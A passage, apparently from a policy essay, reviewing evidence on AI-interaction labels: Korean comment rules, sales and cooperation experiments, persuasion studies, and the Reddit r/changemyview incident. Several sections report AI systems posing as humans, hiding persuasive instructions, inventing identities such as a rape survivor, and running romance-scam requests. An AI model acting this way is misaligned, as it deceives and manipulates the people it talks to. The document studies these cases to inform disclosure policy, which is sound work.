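The real-name rule also covered much more than abuse. Caragliano cites Park Dae-sung, who wrote nearly 300 posts on Daum's Agora forum in 2008 and early 2009 under the name Minerva, many of them attacking the government's economic policy. The authorities traced and arrested him, and a court later acquitted him. The case gave heavy posters who read about it a good reason to write less about the economy, but no new reason to swear less at other commenters.

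Visibility works through embarrassment, which doesn't require a complaint or police involvement. Cho and Kwon also measured visibility. All 26 sites let people comment through either an ordinary account or a social media account, which showed their profile picture and linked to their page. Of the comments with a linked profile, 10.7 per cent were abusive, compared with 17.0 per cent of the rest.

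Linking a profile was voluntary, however, and people who plan to insult strangers will probably not link one, so part of the gap between users with and without linked profiles must come from who chose to link. The gap also varied with how much people wrote. There was almost no difference among people who wrote one to three comments (13.0 and 13.1 per cent), but a clear one among those who wrote four to nine (13.5 and 20.7). It was larger still among the heaviest commenters (5.6 and 17.2), but Cho and Kwon attribute that mostly to a few extreme users, such as one without a linked profile who was abusive in 32 of 48 comments and one with a profile who wrote 119 comments and was abusive in none.

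The two forums of 2007 provide only weak evidence that showing readers real names reduces abuse. Slander was much rarer on the newspaper forum, where readers saw real names, at 19 per cent of posts against 31 per cent on the portal before the rule. Swearing was not much rarer there, and in June and July 2006 it was slightly more common.

A better test came in March 2020, when Naver, the largest Korean portal, began showing every news commenter's past comments to anyone who clicked on them. Lee and Bang (2021), in *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments*, compared Naver's comments with Daum's before and after the change. Comments on Naver became longer and more positive, though their quality did not improve. Naver applied the change to everyone, so the result can't be explained by polite people choosing to take part. The change involved no legal names, so a visible record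 of behaviour under a pseudonym was apparently enough to affect tone.

Naver's own figures show a larger change. According to Bu's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*, the company deleted 63.3 per cent fewer abusive comments in June 2020 than at the start of the year, while the total number of comments fell by only 0.7 per cent. But Naver had also let users block individual commenters in April and improved its automatic filter in June. It said the public histories reduced how much abuse people wrote and the other two changes reduced how much of it people saw, but it did not publish a way to separate these effects.

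Some of the abusers seem to have moved to Instagram and other global networks as the Korean portals became stricter, as Lee Jin-gyu described in *Portal's 'Clean Declaration'*. Abusers could also avoid the real-name rule by switching sites, which limits how much any identity rule that covers only particular sites can protect their targets.

Cho and Kwon cite a 2013 comparison from outside Korea, in which Halpern and Gibbs found more impolite comments on YouTube than on Facebook, where people are easier to identify. Unlike YouTube comments, Facebook comments also go out to friends and family, so the effects of audience and identity are hard to separate. But being seen by people who know you is a large part of visibility.

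A more sceptical view is that identity has little to do with hostility. Asia Economy's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* reports research finding that hostile online discussions come mainly from people who are hostile in general, and much less from the online setting. If so, neither tracing people nor showing who they are would make them kinder. Showing who they are could still lead them to comment less or leave, which would explain why Naver's comments improved in tone but not in quality.

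When politicians talked about bringing verification back, a Korean industry representative told ETNews that it would make little difference to the big portals as long as people's names stayed hidden. The large sites could already identify most of their users and still had abusive comments.

### What an AI label makes visible

An AI interaction label is much closer to visibility than to traceability, because the person in the conversation sees it. Visibility is the more promising of the two on the Korean evidence, where displaying information about speakers had better results than storing it.

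The resemblance is incomplete, because visibility restrained Korean commenters through their concern for what friends or other readers thought of them. With a chatbot, the deployer is the party with a reputation to lose, and a label that reads "You are chatting with an AI" does not identify the deployer.

In some settings, users know who runs a bot without being told. A bot on a furniture shop's website plainly belongs to the shop, so if it gives false stock levels, the customer knows whom to blame. But if a labelled account sends a voter private messages about a candidate, the voter learns that the sender is a machine without learning who runs it. The label may make the voter more wary, but it doesn't embarrass the campaign that sent the messages. To do that, the notice would also have to name the deployer, as purpose disclosure would. Naming the deployer is the nearest equivalent to the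 profile picture beside a Korean comment.

The AI counterpart of traceability would be a record, open to investigators, of who operates each bot. It might help the police find a fraudster afterwards, but judging by the Korean forums, it would do little to change the everyday conduct of bots whose operators don't expect complaints.

The social media profiles also show how a label's effect can be overestimated. People who linked their profiles wrote fewer abusive comments, partly because polite people were more willing to link them. Honest companies will likewise be more willing to label their bots, so within a few years labelled bots will probably mislead customers less often than unlabelled ones. Much of that difference will come from which companies chose to comply, and a regulator who credits all of it to the label will overestimate the effect of the next label. Comparing the same bots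 with and without a notice would avoid this mistake.

Swearing on the portal forum began to fall while the rule was in the news. Measurements of AI labels from 2026 and 2027 will also come from a period when the notices are new and people are talking about them, so they may show larger effects than the same notices will have once users are used to seeing them.

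## What an AI label changes in buying, cooperation and trust

People often buy less, cooperate less and trust less when they learn that they are dealing with a machine. Two experiments published in 2019, the year California's SB 1001 took effect, made this widely known, but both used bots much simpler than today's. Newer experiments still find that people tend to be reluctant to engage with a labelled AI at first, though in some this reluctance faded as people spent more time with it.

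### Two experiments from 2019

For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured, which suited the chatbots of the time. Some chatbots never disclosed what they were, while others did so at the start of the call, after the conversation, or after the customer had bought something, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

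The undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 per cent, so a chatbot that identified itself at once sold roughly as well as an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, had shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attributed this to prejudice, since the chatbot was equally competent whether or not it was disclosed.

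The customers may have had better reasons than that. Someone choosing a financial product might want a seller who can answer an unexpected question, or who would be embarrassed to sell them something unsuitable. The experiment can't show whether the label kept customers from good deals or bad ones, because it measured purchases but not whether customers were later glad of them.

The other experiment tested cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is always tempted to defect. The bots ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged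 defection.

The researchers told roughly half the participants the truth about whether their partner was a bot and lied to the rest. This let them separate the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of believing that the partner is a bot.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

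Participants cooperated with bots 46 per cent of the time and with humans 41 per cent, counting both true and false labels. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. This belief made no clear difference in the first round, but it reduced cooperation from the second round through the 50th, whether the partner had just cooperated or defected.

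Part of the gap may have come from the bots' behavior. S++ lowers its expectations when a partner defects, and then becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Its expectations ended up lower with people who knew it was a bot, so a little initial distrust could have led to more distrust.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy without deception, telling 190 more people that their partner was a bot and that the data suggested people did better by treating it as human. These people behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

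People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so distrust of the bots probably cost participants money. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether society might let some bots pass as human, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that prejudice can't affect the result. People would have to agree to this in advance, because a bot that asked for permission to pass as human would reveal that it was a bot. The argument works best where both sides gain from cooperation, as in this game, and less well for a sales bot, which may gain when the customer makes a mistake.

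### Whether the penalty has shrunk

The 80 per cent fall in sales is the most striking figure in this research, but it is a poor guide to other settings. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a similar field experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. A voice chatbot rang the drivers to offer them loads. When it introduced itself as an AI, drivers were about 11 percentage points less likely to respond. The share who showed interest in taking the load did not fall, according to the full results in the online appendix.

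The setting is a better explanation for this than progress since 2019, because the calls took place in 2022 or earlier, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT. A driver with an empty truck wants the load no matter who calls about it, while a customer who gets an unexpected sales call is looking for a reason to hang up.

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five standard economic games in pairs, and ChatGPT could make the decisions for one member of each pair. Players treated their partner worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding.

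| Share of players who... | Human deciding | ChatGPT deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Chose the joint project, which pays only if both choose it (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common option (coordination game) | 69% | 60% |

Players also offered ChatGPT about 6 per cent less when dividing a sum of money. A real person still received whatever ChatGPT won, so a smaller offer to the AI was also a smaller offer to that person.

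The seven-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma is smaller than the ten-point gap from 2019, but the experiments differ too much to show a decline. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT before did not penalise it significantly less, whereas Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI softened the reaction to a disclosed chatbot. Older players and those who already thought AI trustworthy penalised ChatGPT less, so attitudes may matter more than past use.

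Repeated dealings, unlike mere familiarity, seem to reduce people's reluctance to choose labelled bots. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people who chose partners from a mixed group of humans and large language model bots. The bots behaved more generously than the humans, but when they had no labels, people credited their good behaviour to humans. When the bots were labelled, people chose them less often at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted the human partners because the labels let people link the generous behaviour to bots.

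In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), participants in a repeated trust game initially showed no preference for humans or AI. They came to trust the AI more over time and forgave its uncooperative moves more readily. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and chatted with it between rounds. Cooperation was high, but no group played an unidentified AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the opponent is an AI.

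Labelling an AI can even lead people to help it more. Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) gave people computer-controlled teammates and measured how much extra effort people made to compensate for those teammates. People made about a third less of this effort for teammates with human-like cues than for teammates labelled as artificial, although both kinds behaved identically.

Other research covers people who disclose using AI in their own work. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The effect was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), traced the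 loss of trust to a sense that the person's way of working was unusual, less committed and less authentic.

These findings apply only loosely to chatbots, since a chatbot labeled as AI has not skimped on its own work. They may apply better to the company using it, because a customer who hoped to reach a person may conclude that the company didn't care enough to employ one, and a label confirms that suspicion.

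Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. The games suggest that it fades as people have good experiences with a particular kind of partner, but there is little sign that it has faded just because AI is common. Labels will therefore probably hurt a company making a single sales call more than a good chatbot with regular users, who have many chances to learn that it is reliable.

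### What a deployer gains by hiding the label

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes Javo, an AI sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations and tested on 85 shopping sites. Revenue per visitor was 10 per cent higher with Javo than with no agent. Javo performed about as well as human sales staff, at 1.8 per cent of their cost per conversation.

If a label cut such an agent's sales by four fifths, as in the 2019 calls, the agent would make a fifth of the sales at 1.8 per cent of the cost, or about 9 per cent of a human's cost per sale. The company would still want to use the agent, and would have a strong reason to hide that it is an AI to recover the lost sales.

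Whether a company profits from hiding an AI label depends on how likely it is to get caught. If a hypothetical shop earns $100,000 a month through its bot and a label would reduce that by 10 per cent, hiding the label is worth $120,000 a year. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, getting caught would have to cost the shop more than $2.4 million for labelling to be the cheaper choice. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation under California's SB 1001, that is 960 proven violations. The law has had no public enforcement, so the real chance of a penalty has probably been well below 5 per cent.

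Customers can also punish a company for hiding its AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when other people discovered undisclosed AI use. That is a serious risk for a bank with millions of regular customers, but a seller who deals with each customer once has little trust to lose, and a scammer can change names.

Schilke and Reimann point out that a loss of trust after disclosure penalises those who comply, even when their work is equally good, and encourages others to conceal. This is an argument for making labels compulsory and enforcing them, since sellers who leave off a voluntary or unenforced label take sales from those who include it.

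Ordinary people may feel this incentive less than companies do. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players could let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so in 38 per cent of decisions when their partner would know and 41 per cent when the partner wouldn't, a small but real difference. But the players had only modest sums at stake, unlike a sales department with targets to meet.

A company can also comply with a labelling law and still offset the label's effect. Xu and colleagues gave some versions of their trucking chatbot human-sounding hesitations and exclamations, such as "um" and "well". The human-sounding chatbot that disclosed it was an AI got about as many responses as the plain version that did not, and the share of drivers who showed interest in the load was 15 percentage points higher. Disclosure still reduced responses, since the human-sounding version without it had a response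 rate about 5.5 points higher. The platform adopted the human-sounding speech.

In the call scripts reproduced in the appendix, the disclosing chatbot introduced itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "smart customer service". In its next turn it said "I'm the dispatcher", as the undisclosed versions did. A driver could easily have heard the whole introduction and still thought the caller was human. A regulator who checked only whether the chatbot had given notice would pass this call. A better test would be to call some of the drivers afterwards and ask who they thought they had spoken to.

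### Before, during or after the conversation

Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when disclosure came late. Late disclosure suits the seller, because the company can say it was honest and the customer has already heard the whole pitch. A notice after the purchase helps the customer only if there is still time to cancel. Laws such as the EU's AI Act rule out late disclosure by requiring notice by the first interaction.

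In the romance-scam experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human partner and with an AI partner instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more than the human, and 46 per cent complied with its request, significantly more than complied with the human's. Some briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was.

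The researchers then told participants that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. So the clues had been there, but people used them only after someone raised the possibility. Choosing between two partners when one is known to be an AI is much easier than suspecting a single partner unprompted, so an early notice that only says "some users here may be bots" would help less than this result suggests.

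Notices can also appear during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI's manipulative tactics to users. Those who saw it rated the AI's good intentions at 3.5 on average, against 5.0 for those who didn't. They also intended to rely less on its advice, though this effect was smaller than the fall in trust. Even after the researchers told everyone the AI's true incentive at the end, the group that had not seen the tactics exposed rated its advice more highly than the group that had.

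This suggests that an explanation at the end doesn't fully undo the effect of a conversation, though people might also have stuck to their earlier ratings to be consistent. Either way, the earlier warning worked better. Both groups trusted AI in general less after the experiment than before, so a manipulative chatbot can damage the reputation of honest ones even when the user finds out.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which timely disclosure appeared insufficient to protect buyers. One group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products throughout the session. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants found the full explanation afterwards more informative than the labels they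 had seen while shopping.

The two experiments measured different things, but their disclosures can still be compared. Shoppers who saw the "Sponsored" label learned that a product was sponsored but had to work out what the chatbot was doing with it, while the DISARM interface pointed to the manipulation itself. An AI interaction label is closer to the "Sponsored" label but reveals even less, since it doesn't mention that the chatbot has anything to sell.

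*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that a detailed note about AI use lowered trust, while a one-line note left it about where it was with no note. With so few readers, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the short note. Even so, a company choosing between a short label and a full explanation would have good commercial reasons to prefer the short one.

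Companies may also try to soften the notice by giving a reason for using AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment in which an AI agent calls customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments and tells some of them why the company uses AI for the call. The advice that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave their players failed, but it asked them to overlook the fact that they were playing with a bot, which is harder to accept than a reason such as a shorter wait.

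### Reminders in companion chatbots

Users of companion apps usually know they are talking to software, so a repeated notice, such as the one New York requires every three hours, has to serve some purpose other than telling them so.

Supporters can argue that people may know they are talking to an AI without keeping it in mind. After two hours of affectionate conversation, a user may respond to the chatbot much as they would to a friend, and a reminder could restore some distance. The loss of trust that hurts a seller would then protect the user, who might reveal fewer secrets or question bad advice. The truck drivers offer some indirect support, since they were more willing to share information with the chatbot when it sounded human. Cues about whether a speaker is human can therefore affect how much people reveal, even in a short business call.

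The case against reminders starts from the same loss of trust. Customers in the 2019 sales calls found a disclosed bot less empathetic. If a lonely user reacts the same way to each reminder, they lose some comfort, and they may have nobody else to turn to. A reminder while the user is describing a bereavement could feel like a rebuff. Gausen and colleagues warn, without testing it, that explicit reminders could disrupt experiences that users have chosen for their realism.

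Reminders might also have no effect. Gausen and colleagues cite research showing that people perceive a synthetic voice as more of a person than text, even when they know it is artificial. If attachment doesn't depend on mistaking the AI for a person, correcting that mistake won't weaken the attachment. The trucking chatbot also suggests this, since a few hesitations in its speech were enough to offset the disclosure.

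Most of this evidence comes from strangers in short encounters, so it is of little use for predicting how a label affects somebody who has talked to the same AI companion for a year. A good trial would randomly assign users of one app to different reminder schedules and follow them for months. It would have to measure loneliness and contact with other people as well as time in the app, because a user who logs off sooner might be calling a friend or might just be miserable. It should also report results for the loneliest users separately, since a small average benefit could hide harm to them.

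Because reminders appear only every three hours, a person who talks to a companion for two hours every night sees the notice at the start but never a reminder. Reminders reach only people who talk for hours at a stretch, who are probably among the most attached. Any benefit or harm from reminders would therefore fall first on the users who are most vulnerable and in need of help.

### What people make of a missing label

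Labelling some bots can help the rest pass as human. On a hypothetical dating site with 100 accounts, 20 of them bots, any account has a 20 per cent chance of being a bot if none are labelled. If 15 of the bots get labels, only 5 of the remaining 85 accounts are bots, or about 6 per cent. Users are right to trust unlabelled accounts a little more, but that trust also helps the five unlabelled bots, whose operators had the most reason to hide them.

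People already tend to assume that a partner is human. In one version of the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT, and others did so for 41 per cent of decisions. Yet they treated the unknown partner as well as they treated a known human. Another 647 people were able to pick out the AI's decisions only if they also saw the written reasons for them.

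People gave the same benefit of the doubt to the unlabelled bots in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and to the AI partner in the romance-scam study. None of the three experiments mixed labelled bots with unlabelled ones, so they show how much benefit of the doubt people already give, but not how much more they would give under a labelling law.

Readers of written work seem to react the opposite way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, describes readers who suspect AI authorship without any label to prompt them. It cites earlier research in which people lost trust in AI-written content mainly when they believed that only some of the material came from AI. Amazon's bookshop is such a place, so readers can suspect any book there. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers of research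 abstracts speculated about the origin of the text when there was no disclosure. A disclosure settled the question and made the text seem more trustworthy.

The difference may arise because a reader who suspects that AI wrote a book can choose another, while someone who suspects they are talking to a chatbot has to ask to find out, and risks offending a real person. If so, a missing label would mostly help deceptive chatbots in conversation, but in bookshops it would mostly hurt human authors, who have no label to prove that they wrote the work themselves.

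Which reaction prevails in conversation will probably depend on how many bots people catch. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who constantly meet hard-to-detect AI will become suspicious of everyone, which is tiring for them and unfair to honest strangers. Consistent labelling should delay that suspicion, but a few well-publicised scams by unlabelled bots could bring it on quickly.

### Getting used to the notice

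Notices have less effect as people see more of them. Gausen and colleagues say that the effect of interface labels can wear off through habituation, and that it also depends on where the label sits and how much attention users can spare. Many people, for example, dismiss cookie banners unread. Korea's real-name rule may have weakened in the same way, since Cho and Kwon suggested that commenters had stopped thinking about verification after five years.

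Habituation is hard to spot in sales figures because it can have the same effect as growing trust, and companies would be equally pleased with either. If customers buy as much from a labelled bot in 2028 as from an unlabelled one, they may have learned that such bots are reliable, as the players in the games did. Or they may no longer notice the label, in which case it doesn't protect them.

Asking customers after the conversation whether they were dealing with a person or an AI would show whether the label informed them. If most of them know it was an AI and buy anyway, the label has worked. If their answers are no more accurate than those of customers who saw no label, the notice needs a new design or position, even if companies display it as required. Regulators could repeat the survey every year at little cost, and it would also detect labels that companies had made too small to read.

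## What an AI label changes in persuasion

People often buy less from a chatbot once they know it is an AI, but the chatbot seems to change their opinions about as much as before. In the most direct comparison so far, telling people what a chatbot was trying to achieve cut its influence roughly in half, while an AI label alone made no measurable difference.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, even when the humans chose their topics and prepared in advance. The AI advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If people are persuaded mostly by the information, a label saying an AI supplied it may not make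 much difference.

### One chatbot, three notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect. The researchers gave each of 1,500 British adults one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated their support again.

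The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- One group saw no notice.
- A second group saw a card, for at least ten seconds, saying that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Banners repeated the message above and below the chat.
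- A third group saw the same card with more on it. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, said that it had instructions to change their opinion and not to tell them so, and quoted those instructions. The banners also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

The chatbot's server did not know which notice anyone had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

| | No label | AI label | AI label plus purpose and instructions |
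|---|---|---|---|
| People | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average rise in support, out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Explicitly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

When an experiment finds no significant difference, the label may do nothing, or the experiment may be too small to detect its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to tell these apart. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as too small to matter. The test ruled out both a decrease and an increase in persuasion of more than 3.7 points.

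After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. These results are hard to reconcile with an AI label that removed more than about two of the chatbot's 12.6 points, or a sixth of its influence, but they are consistent with a label that removed one point.

The notice about the chatbot's purpose lowered persuasion by about 6.8 points, and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. People who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, argued back more, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. Only 79 per cent of them remembered the notice afterwards. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the estimated reduction among those who did remember it was about 8.6 points.

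These figures apply to issues where chatbots persuade well, since the researchers picked the 60 proposals mostly for that reason. Participants also had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a real voter could close the window after seeing either notice. The experiment can't show how many would.

### Why the AI label did nothing

Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98 per cent of the people who saw no label. Nearly 30 per cent of that unlabelled group remembered seeing a label. People probably recognised the chatbot by its polished, fact-heavy replies, and few people taking an online survey in 2026 would expect a human to answer at once.

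The label was also hard to miss, and 98 per cent of those who saw it recalled it. So the experiment is good evidence that an AI label does little to protect people who already know they are talking to an AI, as most users of openly artificial chatbots do. It can't show what a label does for people who believe they are talking to a human, the group that bot-disclosure laws most need to help.

### When people believe the chatbot is human

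Testing how an AI label affects persuasion requires deceiving some people about the speaker. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

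Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the description people got nor whether the model wrote in a more human style made a significant difference.

The deception only partly worked. Among people in the "expert" group, 45 per cent wrote comments showing they thought the expert was human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. But calling the speaker an "expert" did not explicitly identify it as human, so the study is a weaker test of the label than it appears.

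Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) went much further with the deception in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their participants had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a related conspiracy theory. The researchers told some participants that they would debate the theory with an AI. They told others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, with a matching backstory. For this second group, the chatbot's replies arrived after a delay and included occasional spelling mistakes. The study ran only in office hours.

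Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought their partner was human. Participants found the AI more threatening and less neutral, whereas Ballot and colleagues had expected the label to help because people might see a machine in the opposite way.

The gap of 6 points is probably too large. The researchers dropped 87 people, about a third of those told their partner was human, because they doubted it, and the people who remained may have been the most trusting. If those 87 had changed their minds by 7 points, like the AI group, the average for everyone told their partner was human would be about 11. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would be about 9, and most of the gap would disappear. Some people outside the laboratory would also doubt a bot that poses as human, so the lower averages are a better guide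 to what a label would do there.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and because attitudes to chatbots have become more negative. The stronger deception may also have contributed.

Other evidence is closer to the result of Boissin and colleagues. *Artificial Influence?* recruited 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief, and told each of them that they were talking to a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the label did not appear to affect persuasion. But Boissin and colleagues cite what looks like an earlier version of the study as finding that the human expert was more persuasive.

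On some subjects, including health, an AI label therefore probably reduces the influence of a chatbot that successfully poses as human, but it may make no difference on others. Nobody has yet shown that a label reduces influence as reliably as disclosing the chatbot's purpose does.

### Rating a message and being moved by it

Written messages are a useful comparison because readers often can't tell who wrote them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

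With no label, 39 per cent of people thought a human had written the message and 31 per cent thought an AI had, while the rest were unsure. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. But the AI-labelled messages were about as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between the two groups was 0.11 points. The confidence interval includes a loss of up to 1.7 points from the label, so it could still have had a small effect.

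The label in that study was also more flattering than a legal notice, because it called the model an expert. The researchers chose the four policies because people had weak opinions on them. Older people were the exception to the general result, responding about three points less to the AI label than to the human one.

Other researchers seem to have found the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes experiments in which people thought less of a message once they learned that an AI had written it. In one, by Teigen and colleagues, participants judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another, by Karinshak and colleagues, people disliked vaccine messages that carried an AI label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports a similar bias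 in how much people trusted comments, depending on whether they thought a human or an AI had written them.

These experiments mostly asked people to rate how persuasive a message was, and those ratings partly reflect people's opinion of AI. Gallegos and colleagues instead asked people for their view of the policy before and after reading, and calculated the change. A reader might give an AI's argument for importing medicines a low score but still remember how much cheaper the medicines are abroad, and so end up supporting the policy.

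Several studies have measured both trust and persuasion in the same people. In one, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to apologise.

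*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found a similar pattern for a misleading article. Warning readers in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's effect on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims reduced that effect.

Ratings still matter, because people who think little of a message may not read it, share it or act on it. One experiment that Noels and colleagues describe found people more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. But in research described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they believed it came from an AI.

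A label can also fail because readers don't notice it. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice barely changed people's ratings. Only about 42 per cent of those who read the labelled text noticed that it mentioned a source.

### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, revealed that outside researchers had been secretly running AI accounts there. The experiment stopped after a public outcry. Reddit then let the moderators release the accounts' comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how the accounts used claims of identity and authority.

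The accounts hid that they were AI, that they were part of an experiment, and that researchers controlled them. According to the moderators, they also posed as people with invented backgrounds, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some arguments used personal details, such as a user's likely age and politics, that another AI had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

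An AI label would have made the invented lives useless, because nobody takes a bot's word on what it is like to survive a rape. In a debate about sexual violence, that experience may be the main reason to listen to someone. An identity label should affect persuasion most when an argument depends on the speaker's experience, but the experiments have hardly tested this. The chatbots described above mostly argued from facts, which readers can weigh no matter who presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI starts to imitate human appeals.

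The label would also have alerted the moderators, who could have removed the accounts at once because the forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments. On a forum like this, a label may protect people mainly by letting moderators act, even if readers ignore it.

But a label would not have told readers who ran the accounts, what the accounts were for, or that they were using guesses about the reader. Arguments that relied on facts would probably have worked about as well with a label. None of the accounts was labelled, so the case offers no comparison that could measure any of this.

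California's SB 1001 would not have applied, since the accounts were not trying to sell anything or influence an election. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act was not yet in force. It would probably cover accounts that reply to people as these did, unless the researchers could rely on the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research.

### Purpose disclosure as a legal duty

The EU already requires something close to purpose disclosure for political advertising. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, a political advertisement must be labeled as one and name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target it, the recipient must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose its approach as a model for them, in addition to the AI label.

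"Dave", the invented campaign chatbot, poses as a retired neighbour. Under SB 1001, a court might have to decide whether his made-up life counts as "content". A purpose rule would require the campaign to have Dave say whom he works for and that he is trying to win a vote, even if everything else he says is true. The same rule would have required the Reddit accounts to disclose who ran them and, if the rule copied the advertising regulation in full, that they were using personal data.

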